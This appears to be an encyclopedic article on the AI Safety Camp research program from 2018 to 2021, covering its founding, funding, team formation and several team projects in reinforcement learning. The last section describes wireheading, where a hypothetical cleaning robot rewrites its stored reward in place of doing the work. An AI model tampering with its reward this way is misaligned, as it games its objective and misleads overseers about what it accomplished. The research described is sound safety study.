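# AI Safety Camp, 2018–2021: the research program and the evidence on its outcomes

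## How the camp began and what it set out to do

AI Safety Camp is a program in which small teams of newcomers to AI safety research each carry out a short research project. Volunteers started it in 2018 and had run five editions by the end of May 2021, three in person in Spain and the Czech Republic and two online. The organisers number these editions AISC1 to AISC5. Each had between 20 and 28 participants and cost no more than about €21,000.

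AI safety researchers study how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend, and how to keep powerful systems from causing serious damage when they do not. The field includes mathematics, experiments on machine-learning systems and work on policy.

AI safety was a young field when the camp began. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) called the safety of artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities about as broad as a person's) an "emerging field". A year earlier, the researcher Victoria Krakovna (2017), who later commented on the camp teams' proposals, gave an overview of the field's open questions that included a list of the research teams then active.

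Newcomers to AI safety had few ways into the field in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, ran a summer program for mathematicians and programmers that included several days of research with its staff. MIRI (2019) advertised that year's program as the fifth annual one, so it already existed in 2017, but attending required about two weeks in the San Francisco Bay Area. Internships were also scarce. When MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley brought their research interns together for a weekend in August 2018, CHAI (2018) listed twelve of them. Policy work was no easier to get into. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, the fund manager Helen Toner agreed with a group of applicants that AI governance was "immature and hard to enter". Openings were limited because people usually learn research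 by working with someone who already does it, and the few people who did had little time to spare.

### From a conference to a hostel in Las Palmas

Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics, worked at a research lab in Umeå, Sweden, and had studied AI safety online for about a year. She wanted people to work with. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global London, a conference of the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. She looked for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in her position, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to do research together.

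According to the organisers' report on the first camp, which Linsefors co-wrote, the others joined largely by accident. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors explaining the idea during an office hour of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. Remmelt Ellen, who managed operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, met her at the home where she was couchsurfing. She and Ellen set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a mathematician then working as a data scientist, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first call.

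A core team formed within a week. McGrath took charge of preparing the teams, Ellen of meetings and logistics, Schoots of interviews and the programme, and Kristoffersson of international contacts. The organisers were only slightly more established in AI safety than the people they hoped to help. McGrath was about to start an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kristoffersson had done contract work there, while Linsefors and Schoots were still trying to move into the field.

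The organisers planned a main camp for July 2018 in Berlin or the United Kingdom, with a small pilot in April to test the format. Maia Pasek, who died before the camp took place, suggested Gran Canaria for the pilot because it was cheap and warm, and people on the island could help with the venue. 32 people applied, far more than a twelve-person holiday flat would hold. The organisers booked a whole hostel in Las Palmas and turned the pilot into the full event, which left them three months less to plan. They later blamed the rush for "costly mistakes", such as comparing too few venues.

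Money was a smaller problem. The camp cost €11,572, excluding some items that organisers paid for themselves. The donors were the Centre for Effective Altruism (€2,961); MIRI (€3,223); Greg Colbourn (€3,430), who was setting up a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool; and Lotta and Claes Linsefors (€4,000). MIRI, one of the field's best-known institutes, gave nearly a quarter of the donations, even though the event was untested and its organisers had little standing in the field.

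### Aims and success criteria

In February 2018 the organisers published a plan with four aims:

1. Get people started on concrete research intended to lead to published papers.
2. Use expert time efficiently, because few experts were available to train or organise newcomers.
3. Create a clear path from being interested or concerned to being an active researcher.
4. Test a new method for growing research fields that are short of skilled people.

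The second aim explains much of the design. Participants would propose projects, form teams around the most popular ones and prepare together online before meeting in person. An advisor, an experienced researcher who comments on a team's work without joining the team, would help at only two points: for one or two sessions of several hours while the project took shape, and for about as long again once there was a draft to read. Between those points, participants would have to do for each other what a supervisor normally does.

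The camp was for people who already thought AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) was important, and it did not try to persuade anyone of this. It had no teachers and was not a summer school. Linsefors and her co-organisers thought that converting researchers from neighbouring fields was a different project that would mix badly with the camp.

They illustrated the plan with an imagined example of a successful team. The team works on interruptibility, the problem of designing a system that lets people stop it, and tests several approaches in small simulated worlds published by the AI company DeepMind. An advisor puts the team in touch with a DeepMind engineer. The team finishes a draft at the camp, revises it after comments, and has it accepted to a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

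A new team can finish a project in a few months only if it is tractable, close to existing work and easy to divide among several people. The organisers saw that these requirements favour small extensions of other people's papers. They accepted this partly because they also wanted to produce researchers, who could take on riskier work later. Yet their plan described the goal as primarily research output. If a participant wrote a modest paper and then spent ten years in the field, that would be a poor result by the plan's stated goal but an excellent one for producing researchers.

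The success criteria divided along the same line. The organisers' report of 2018 gave two:

- Three or more draft papers that the research community considers promising.
- Three or more participants with funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy within a year of the camp.

Both came from the February plan, which had allowed six months for the papers, so the organisers did not invent either one to fit the results. They had meant both for the larger July camp and carried them over to the pilot when it grew.

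Both success criteria have weaknesses. The paper criterion leaves unclear who would judge the paper, since "the research community" could mean a conference's reviewers or two friendly advisors. The career criterion is easier to check, but three people out of about twenty is a low target when, according to the organisers, many participants were already junior researchers. The organisers declared it met less than a month after a ten-day event, so it is hard to attribute the result to the camp alone. Neither criterion measures the second or fourth aim. A camp could have met both criteria while wasting its advisors' time, and meeting them would not have shown whether the new method worked better than an older one.

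### The five editions

Most of the original team were exhausted after Gran Canaria and did not want to lead another camp soon. Some of the participants and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism took over and ran the second camp that October. AI Safety Camp advertised it as being in Prague, but the venue was in Loutí, outside the city.

The organisers had tentatively planned to hold the third camp at Colbourn's hotel in Blackpool around March 2019, but according to AI Safety Camp's statistics, it took place in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019. Blackpool hosted an AI safety event that August, which Linsefors (2019) announced in *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop* as a four-day workshop separate from the camp. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's long-run future, had paid out $25,000 for the camp in March 2019. At that spring's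 exchange rate, this was roughly the €21,980 that the Madrid organisers recorded as income, so the fund probably paid for nearly all of the camp.

The fourth edition was to be the first outside Europe. AI Safety Camp invited applications for a camp in Toronto in early May 2020, with free room and board. EA Funds (2019) had listed a $29,000 grant for it from the Long-Term Future Fund. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the camp met online instead, on nearly the planned dates. Without a venue to pay for, the organisers spent little more than a quarter of the $40,014 they had raised. The remaining $28,852 covered the whole fifth edition, for which they raised no new money. That edition was online from the start and ran for four months, whereas the earlier ones had built up to about ten days of full-time work.

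The table follows the camp's own statistics except for the number of teams in 2021.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Participants | Teams | Organisers | Planned budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 | Nandi Schoots, Linda Linsefors, Tom McGrath, David Kristoffersson, Remmelt Ellen, Anne Wissemann | No source found | €11,572 |
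| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Loutí, near Prague | 27 | 10 | Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Anne Wissemann, Jiří Nadvorník, Kristina Nemcova, Jessica Cooper | €14,805 | €14,762 |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 | Remmelt Ellen, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Johannes Heidecke, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Kristina Nemcova, Brandon Perry, Fabian Steuer | €18,900 | About €20,986 |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online (planned for Toronto) | 24 | 6 | Cynthia Yoon, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Remmelt Ellen, Colin Bested | $40,253 | $11,162 |
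| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | 22 | 6 (12 in the camp's statistics) | Remmelt Ellen, Rebecca Baron, Richard Möhn, Max Chiswick, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | $13,433 | $10,191 |

The 2021 camp almost certainly had six teams, not twelve. AI Safety Camp's report on that edition presented six teams and named their 23 members. Without Chiswick, who was also an organiser, they account for all 22 participants. Twelve teams would have had fewer than two members each, in a program built on teamwork. The error seems to have carried over into a later fundraising appeal, which cited 8 editions and 74 teams. That total matched the statistics only if the 2021 camp counted as twelve teams.

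The figures for the first camp also differ slightly between sources. The 2018 report lists 32 applicants and 25 acceptances, with four of those accepted unable to come, which would leave 21 participants. The later statistics list 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants. The differences are minor, but numbers from the early editions are best treated as accurate to within a person or two.

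The camp's organisers changed over the five editions. Ellen alone was involved in all of them, and in the second he only advised. Linsefors, whom the later appeal credits with having "initiated and spearheaded" the camp, helped to organise only the first of the five. She was among the MIRI participants at that intern workshop in August 2018 and did not organise another camp until the eighth edition, in 2023. Former participants often became organisers. In Madrid, seven participants were also organisers, and five of those seven had attended before. Because some people attended more than once, somewhat fewer people filled the 121 places in the participant column.

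### Three terms for judging the results

Anyone who wants to know whether the camp worked has to deal with three difficulties, each of which has a standard name.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the camp. Suppose a participant finds a research job in 2019 but would have found the same job in 2020 without the camp. The camp's impact on her career is then one year of research, though anyone who measures impact by counting alumni with jobs would credit the camp with the whole job. Nobody can observe what she would have done otherwise, so every estimate of counterfactual impact relies on a comparison with other people or on a guess.

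A *selection effect* is a good outcome that reflects who came to the camp and owes little to what the camp did. For example, a mathematician who attends after deciding to leave his field for AI safety may have a grant six months later, but he might have received it anyway. In the early editions, people mostly selected themselves, by having heard of a small field and being willing to give it several weeks of unpaid work. The organisers accepted roughly two thirds of applicants across the five camps, compared with 49 of 229 in 2022. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation that the camp commissioned, one of the evaluators said he thought the earliest, in-person camps probably drew more heavily on people who lived within reach and on people already interested in AI safety, because the subject was more obscure then.

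*Response bias* is distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not, or when people give answers that are not fully candid. Of the 27 participants at the second camp, 21 filled in the feedback form, and their average willingness to recommend the camp was 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 5. If the other six would each have given a 2, the average for all 27 would have been 4.11. There is no evidence that those six were unhappy, and they may just have been busy. Missing responses can also make the average too low, or leave both extremes overrepresented, since, as Arb Research noted, surveys tend to collect very positive and very negative answers. The effect of less candid answers is harder to estimate, but participants who have just spent ten days with the volunteers who organized the event may be reluctant to give them low ratings.

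### The camp in 2026

The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp ran online from January to April 2026. Robert Kralisch and Ellen coordinated its projects. Linsefors took a break from organising and stayed on as an advisor, as the camp had described when raising money for that edition. For a twelfth edition, the camp sought $126,000 to cover basic costs and up to $180,000 to allow longer planning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, matched donations until 31 March.

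## How a camp worked, from application to final presentation

Linsefors and her co-organisers published their plan for the first camp, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), at the start of February and closed applications on the 12th. They invited all 32 applicants to an interview call and accepted 25.

Accepted applicants could attend only if they found a research team, so for a while they did not know what they would work on or whether they would attend. Teams needed about six weeks to prepare online before the camp opened on 12 April, which left the organisers less than three weeks after the deadline to interview everyone, choose topics and form teams.

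### Who got in

In later editions, the organisers interviewed most, but not all, applicants. The figures below are from AI Safety Camp's own statistics, which differ by a few people from those in the 2018 report on the first camp.

| Edition | Applied | Interviewed | Accepted | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 31 | All invited | 27 | 20 |
| AISC2 | 57 | 44 | 37 | 27 |
| AISC3 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
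| AISC4 | 36 | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| AISC5 | 39 | 28 | 23 | 22 |

The interview was more of a conversation than a test. In the feedback form from the Prague camp, one participant recalled no technical questions, and another thought the call was so unstructured that the organisers would struggle to compare candidates. A third answered written questions instead of having a call. The interviewers also used the call to explain the camp and get people excited about it. They probably learned more about applicants' motivation and free time than about their ability, and one participant suggested that a work test would have been a better way to judge skill.

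In each of the first four editions, between 25% and 30% of the people accepted did not join, compared with one of 23 in 2021. Travel may explain part of the difference, since people who applied for the 2021 camp knew from the start that they would be working from home. The 2020 camp also took place online and still lost a quarter of the people it accepted, but they had applied for a camp in Toronto, and the pandemic had since upset everyone's plans.

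### People first or topics first

After being accepted for the Las Palmas camp, participants listed the topics they wanted to work on. The organisers held a series of calls and formed five teams around the most popular topics.

The organizers could instead have admitted people first and then built teams from them, or formed teams first and admitted only people who fitted them. They could also have fixed the topics before anyone joined a team, or let each team pick its own. At the first camp, by Linsefors's account, they handled admissions, teams and topics by "trying to do everything at the same time". They ended up with five working teams, but participants found the process hard to follow and had to accept conditional places.

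The organisers of all five early editions let participants choose their projects, which led to the same problem each time. The problem is clearest at the Prague camp, because 21 participants described in detail what had gone wrong. The organisers there admitted people first, then collected topic proposals from them, held a vote and formed teams.

Admitting people before forming teams gives everyone a firm place, but the organisers then have to build teams around whatever interests those people have. They also have to find a team for anyone whose interests nobody else shares. One Prague participant wrote that their team had formed only because its members' preferences did not fit anyone else's, which made it "very difficult to work together". Another participant had found only one other person at the camp who was interested in policy.

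Fixing the topics before the teams caused other problems. The vote could favour popular topics over important ones, and one participant thought it had left out some of the more important proposals. A team could also end up with a topic that none of its members had proposed, so that nobody on it had a clear idea of the project's purpose. The organisers had needed to reshuffle teams after the first assignment, so one respondent wanted an algorithm that would assign people so that no two of them would both prefer to swap places.

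The most useful criticism was that many proposals named an interesting area but no research question. One respondent, who had avoided about two groups for this reason, urged the organisers to require every group to write down a question before anyone joined. A team with a question can discard readings that do not help answer it and can see earlier when it has taken on too much. Another participant suggested requiring more depth and concreteness from proposals before the vote.

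The organisers of the first camp had expected this. *AI Safety Research Camp* listed the choice of research question among the main points at which the project could fail, and called for each team to narrow its topic to a single question it could answer in the time available. But narrowing a topic in this way takes an experienced researcher's judgement, which most participants had come to the camp to acquire.

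Neither camp was rated highly on both topic generation and team formation. Participants in Las Palmas gave them 4.17 and 3.39 out of 5, respectively, while participants in Prague gave them 3.19 and 3.95.

The February plan allowed teams of three to five people. In Las Palmas, a five-person team studying human irrationality split into two sub-groups because one of their topics seemed too small for five, so Linsefors and her co-organisers recommended a maximum of four. Of the 20 Prague participants who answered a question about the ideal team size, 14 said four, five said three, and one said 3.5.

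Teams much smaller than four would be more vulnerable to dropouts, since a team of four can lose one member and carry on. In Prague the average team had only 2.7 people, and one participant there described a teammate who kept working hard after they had "effectively lost half our team". A team of three in that position might have had to give up. The organisers did not treat four as a strict limit later on, and two of the six teams in 2021 had five members.

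### Six weeks online

Participants in the first camp joined a team and then had about six weeks to prepare with it over Slack and video calls. The main purpose was to get the reading done, so that nobody had to spend the days in Las Palmas studying papers. Each team decided how to use the time. Some divided the reading among members, and others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers for comment.

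*AI Safety Research Camp* had estimated that this phase would take five to ten hours a week. Participants would mostly work on their own schedules, with a weekly "scrum", a short team meeting to report progress, borrowed from software development. The organisers lengthened the phase slightly for the Prague camp. Their announcement, *What is the AI Safety Camp?* (2018), described seven weeks of online study followed by ten days together. Teams were meant to produce a research paper, a long blog post or a code repository.

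This freedom suited teams that already had a leader or a clear plan, but others lost focus. Members of a team might be travelling or moving house in different weeks, and without a supervisor, nobody was responsible for keeping them on track. Prague participants asked for small compulsory pieces of work, check-ins every week or two, or a project manager in each team. Some also wanted the chance to change teams after the first few weeks, when they knew more about the topic and might have lost interest in it. The organisers could easily have offered any of these, since none requires an expert. The drawback is that volunteers would have been supervising newcomers whom the camp was meant to make more independent.

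### Ten days together

The programme in Las Palmas ran for eleven days, including arrival and departure. After an opening ceremony on the first evening, teams worked for two days, presented their research ideas on the fourth day and took that afternoon off. They worked through the fifth and sixth days, with breaks for support sessions, and had the seventh day free. They spent the next three days on their projects, ending with research presentations and a closing ceremony on day ten. On the eleventh day they filled in a feedback form and went home.

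Linsefors and her co-organisers divided the ten-day camp into three stretches. The workload rose and then eased off in each, so that teams could work in bursts without burning out. Teams did research on seven of the ten days, and only three of those seven were free of presentations, sessions and ceremonies.

The support sessions on days five and six had names from programming and from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and motivation:

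- **Team debugging.** A team looks at how it is working together, finds whatever is slowing it down and tries to fix that.
- **Research ducking.** Programmers sometimes explain a fault aloud to a rubber duck, because they often notice the mistake while explaining it. Participants did this in pairs, with a person as the duck.
- **Hamming circles.** Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. In a Hamming circle, a few people take turns to describe the biggest problem they face while the others ask questions and try to help. In Las Palmas, each circle mixed people from different teams.

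The organisers meant these sessions to help teams past bottlenecks, and a few participants found them surprisingly useful. But the sessions took place during the day, when teams wanted to get on with their research. Linsefors and her co-organisers recommended that future camps hold only Hamming circles and research ducking, not team debugging, and make them optional evening sessions. Teams that were stuck could then get help without slowing down the others.

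Participants organised some of the remaining time themselves, using a blackboard in the dining room to announce yoga, beach walks, mountain hikes and dinners. One gave a talk on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The organisers recommended these activities because participants can supply whatever the organisers have forgotten. Participants also helped with the dishes. Two experienced CFAR workshop mentors, Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, were available to help with personal problems and conflicts within teams, but people got along so well that the mentors held only a handful of one-to-one conversations.

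The Prague camp had more activities. Participants mentioned one-to-one meetings, a puzzle hunt, a day trip, workshops on research productivity and a night of research. Several wanted more sleep. Some found the presentation deadlines very useful, but one person's productivity collapsed after the first presentation because the work felt finished.

### How the camp differed from a summer school

Prague also hosted a separate AI safety summer school in August 2018, two months before the camp there. The two were easy to confuse because the Czech Association for Effective Altruism helped run both, and they shared many organisers and participants. At the summer school, participants attended about 15 hours of talks by speakers including Krakovna, on subjects such as how a machine might infer human preferences from behaviour.

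At the camp, by contrast, participants spent most of their time on their own projects, and senior researchers did not come to lecture. Linsefors and her co-organisers expected each team to have the necessary knowledge between its members, but no individual had to know everything or have done research before. Participants had to learn from teammates or by reading what a lecturer would have taught them at a summer school.

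The organisers did not grade participants. Early on they had considered assessing them so that they could recommend the best ones to senior researchers, but they decided against it because people who felt watched might start competing to display their own work. That was probably good for the teams, but it meant that an employer who wanted to know how well someone had done at the camp had to judge from the team's output, and could not easily tell which member had done what.

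### Finding advisors

*AI Safety Research Camp* called for advisors only at the start and end of a project, because the organisers had asked around informally and concluded that researchers would not agree to a continuing commitment. At three hours a session, this required 6 to 12 hours of expert time per team. The plan described the early sessions as especially valuable, because an active researcher can pass on unpublished information and a sense of which questions people in the field find interesting.

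Krakovna and two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans, were among those who gave feedback on proposals for the first camp. Krakovna had already commented on a draft of the organisers' February plan, and McGrath, one of the organisers, was interning with Evans. The organisers found it harder to get answers from people with whom they had no such connections. Many senior researchers replied slowly when asked to advise, presumably because they were busy.

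Slow replies were a problem because the organisers did not know months ahead what the teams would study. Linsefors and her co-organisers explained that if they waited for the topics before writing to anyone, the answers might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, they would take up the time of many senior researchers who turned out not to specialise in those topics. They had no time to work out a strategy, so they found some advisors and left the teams to contact them.

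Participants usually chose their research question before any expert had looked at their ideas. This was a serious weakness in the design, because that choice needed an expert's judgement more than any other. An advisor who arrives later can improve a project, but will rarely tell a team with five weeks left that it should have chosen a different question.

The organisers hoped that an earlier start would make it easier to get advice in Prague, and for some teams it did. One team received detailed feedback from three advisors. But one participant had expected more support from senior researchers after hearing about it in the interview, another wanted tips on whom to contact, and a third, who worked on AI strategy, found it especially hard to get advice. In later editions the organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors to approach after they had settled on a topic. At best, a few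 teams per camp found a mentor who suited their project. In 2021 two of the six teams listed a mentor. The mentors were Peter Vamplew, who had published on agents with several objectives, and Michael Cohen, whose work one of the teams was extending.

A commenter on *What is the AI Safety Camp?* suggested instead inviting experts to propose projects, then letting them hire junior researchers at universities and guide them systematically, as in most other fields. Defenders of the camp replied mainly that public research money would take too long to get. This was a fair answer about funding, but it did not address supervision. A better reply would have been that the commenter's scheme required far more of the experts' time, which was scarce in the field. An expert who runs a project has to be there every week, but could help several teams in the same month by reading a proposal and a draft from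 each.

### From a hostel to a video call

The original argument for meeting in person was that it would help teams finish their projects. According to *AI Safety Research Camp*, people can explore a topic separately and at different times, but completing a project takes hard work and constant communication, which is easier when everyone is in the same place. A short period of full-time work would also fit into most people's lives more easily than a long one, and participants would get to know people outside their own team.

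In 2020 the pandemic ruled out the in-person camp advertised in *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020!*, so the organisers moved the ten-day sprint to Lifesize, a video-meeting service. The timetable was therefore much like that of the earlier camps, but participants worked from home, in their own time zones, and had no shared kitchen or beach where they could run into other teams.

The 2021 edition, the first that the organisers designed to run online, took place on Zoom over 18 weeks. Teams first discussed and settled on a proposal, then prepared together, and did their most concentrated work in coworking sprints. All six teams presented their findings during a final online weekend. Four teams also had collaborators from outside the camp, who could join calls without needing accommodation.

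The best guide to the weekly workload is the call for the following edition, which had a similar length and schedule. In *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (2021), the organisers asked for one hour on each normal workday and seven hours on each day of a weekend sprint. That comes to five hours in an ordinary week and 19 in a week with a two-day sprint.

If the 2021 teams kept similar weekly hours, they worked at least as much as the Las Palmas teams. In Las Palmas, six weeks of preparation at five to ten hours a week plus seven eight-hour research days comes to roughly 86 to 116 hours. In 2021, eighteen weeks at five hours a week comes to 90 hours, not counting any sprint. These are planned hours, and the real totals were probably lower, since many participants, at least in Prague, thought the preparation had not been intense enough.

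The longer format let participants keep their jobs or stay on their degree courses. It also gave teams time to recover from a bad first idea, and an advisor who took three weeks to reply could still be useful. But some teams had struggled to keep up momentum over six weeks of calls, and teams now had to do so for four months. It was also harder to get to know people on other teams. In both online editions, participants said they were clearly less likely to ask someone from another team for help than a teammate, though the organisers had not asked this at the in-person camps.

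### Projects from mentors and research leads

After 2021 the organisers stopped asking new participants to invent their projects. For the 2022 edition, mentors such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes proposed problems and supervised the work on them, and the organisers invited people who did not yet feel they had the "research taste" to choose their own. From 2023 a research lead proposed each project, picked a team and worked alongside it. That year 22 people applied to be leads and the organisers accepted 14. Team members had to put in at least ten hours a week, according to *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), the organisers wrote that the program's biggest bottleneck was now the individual feedback they gave on every proposal before team members could apply.

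## What the teams studied

Five of the six projects described here are about reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called an *agent*, observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The designer chooses the reward to express an aim. Each of the five teams studied a different way this setup can fail, using small grids, simple video games and short mathematical puzzles.

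### Side effects in gridworlds

An agent can earn its full reward and still do damage. Suppose it earns points only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent knocks the vase over because it loses no points for doing so. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a real room holds too many objects to list.

Researchers often study this problem in a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of these boards that illustrate different safety problems, including side effects. DeepMind (2017) tested two of the best learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the side-effects board, and both took irreversible actions.

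At the Las Palmas camp, Jessica Cooper, Karol Kubicki, Gavin Leech and the organiser Tom McGrath worked on preventing side effects in gridworlds, and they released software. Their project resembled the hypothetical project in the organisers' plan.

The hard part is finding a general rule to replace the endless list of objects. Penalizing every change to the surroundings would keep the agent from doing anything useful. Penalizing only irreversible changes would let it move a chair but not break a vase, yet it would also stop a kitchen robot from cracking an egg. A gridworld can show whether a rule makes the agent walk around the vase, but it is a poor test of whether the rule would work in a kitchen, because the gridworld's designer has already decided what counts as damage.

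### Environments that react to the agent's policy

A second team in Las Palmas dropped the usual reinforcement learning assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) let it depend on the agent's policy as well. They gave the example of a driverless car. If a single car drives cautiously on a randomly chosen day, other drivers treat it like any other car. But if every car of that model is always cautious, people learn this and start cutting it off, so caution brings worse results than the one-day trial suggested.

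The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Someone faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. They may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected them to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Bell and colleagues used smaller sums, with 5 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque box when it is full. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its next random choice, so if the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average, and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. Weighted by how often the agent makes each choice, the overall average is 5 + 5*p*.

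| How often the agent takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes yields 5 more, but the overall average is highest when the agent never does so. A *value-based* agent estimates the reward that each action brings and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. If it starts out choosing at random, it finds that both boxes yield 10 and one box yields 5, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the average reward for each action but leaves the gap between them at 5. Although its estimates stay accurate, the agent keeps shifting towards two boxes until it gets half the reward it would get by always taking one.

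The team proved a general result that includes this case. A policy is *ratifiable* if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would earn more reward than the ones it takes. If an agent's estimates become accurate and it ends up almost always choosing the action it rates highest, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Otherwise, the agent would eventually find a better action and abandon the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which is also the worst policy.

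Some agents never settle on a policy. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. If surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0, always choosing the same city earns nothing. Choosing at random earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. An epsilon-greedy agent, a common type, takes the action it currently rates highest except for a small, shrinking share of random choices. It never splits its choices evenly between the cities, so it cannot settle on the ratifiable policy.

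Softmax agents, another common type, can split their choices because they give each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues simulated these agents in an asymmetric version of the puzzle, with at least 20,000 runs for each setting. The agents reliably found the best mixture as long as their preference for higher-valued actions strengthened slowly enough. The team then constructed a three-action problem in which even softmax agents almost surely never settle on a stable mixture.

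The team suspected that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, so the agent would do best to play rock every time and draw every game. But against an opponent who always plays rock, paper looks better, so the agent switches and the opponent switches with it. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy agents kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals. The team could not prove that this goes on forever.

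The central theorem is strong because it assumes little about how an agent learns, but it applies only to value-based agents, and several of the other results cover only problems with a single state. Bell and colleagues expected most real situations to depend only partly on an agent's policy, as traffic does. Estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions avoids the trap in principle, but they did not know whether it would be practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still discussed Newcomb's problem as a case in which two standard theories of rational choice conflict.

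### Spotting false rewards

A team at the Prague camp studied when an agent can detect that its reward is wrong, as can happen with a faulty sensor or a badly written rule. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) built on a 2017 framework by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in which every state has a true reward and an observed one. The agent sees only the observed reward, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. Everitt and colleagues had proved that no agent can solve this problem in general, because without further assumptions it cannot tell a very good state from a corrupt one that only appears good.

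The team's assumption was that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, while false ones stick out like spikes. The designer supplies a distance *d* between states, and the true rewards *R* of any two states *x* and *y* may differ by no more than that distance:

|*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Corrupt states must break this rule more badly than any honest state appears to. The detection method then has four steps:

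1. For each state, count the other states whose observed rewards differ from its own by more than the distance allows, or add up the sizes of the excesses.
2. Sort the states, worst offenders first.
3. Go down the list and mark each state as corrupt if it still conflicts with any unmarked state.
4. Stop at the first state that has no conflicts left.

This works because honest states never conflict with one another. Once the method has marked all the corrupt states, no conflicts remain.

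One of the team's test boards has five rows and five columns, with a goal worth 10 in the top left corner and true rewards that fall to 6 along the far edges. The top right corner is worth 6, but the agent observes 11. The squares next to it show 7 and 6, and rewards one step apart should differ by at most 1, so the method marks the corner as corrupt. The agent then replaces the 11 with the lowest reward consistent with the uncorrupted squares, which is 7 − 1 = 6, in this case the true reward.

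The team trained agents on this board and on a harder one that also had false rewards along the best route. Some agents received the true rewards, some received the false ones, and some received the false ones but used the detection method. Each run from the starting square is called an episode.

| Board | What the agent learned from | Observed reward per episode | True reward per episode | Episodes needed |
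|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards in corners | False rewards | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| False rewards in corners | True rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| False rewards in corners | False rewards, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| False rewards on the route too | False rewards | 73 | 48 | 4,194 |
| False rewards on the route too | True rewards | 64 | 64 | 45,310 |
| False rewards on the route too | False rewards, with detection | 64 | 64 | 94,380 |

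Without detection, the agent quickly learned to head straight for a false corner. With detection, it did as well as an agent that could see the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes. Mancuso and colleagues warned that the episode counts are noisy. The method worked even on the harder board, where the team's guarantee of a perfect policy does not apply because no best route avoids every corrupt state.

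Results on two tiny boards are weak evidence that the method would work in practice. It also requires someone to supply a distance that fits the true rewards, which takes considerable prior knowledge of those rewards. If a designer doubles all the rewards, the distances must double too. The method would also miss a reward that was wrong across a large region and changed smoothly at the region's edges. The team wanted future work to learn the distance from data.

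The team received the kind of expert help that the camp hoped to arrange. Krakovna and Everitt, whose framework the team was extending, gave feedback on the work, and three other established researchers commented on early proposals.

### Agents that tamper with their own reward

A false reward may be an accident, but an agent could also produce one deliberately, which is called *wireheading*. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats could stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that stores its reward as a number in memory. A sufficiently capable robot might find and change that number instead of cleaning the floor.

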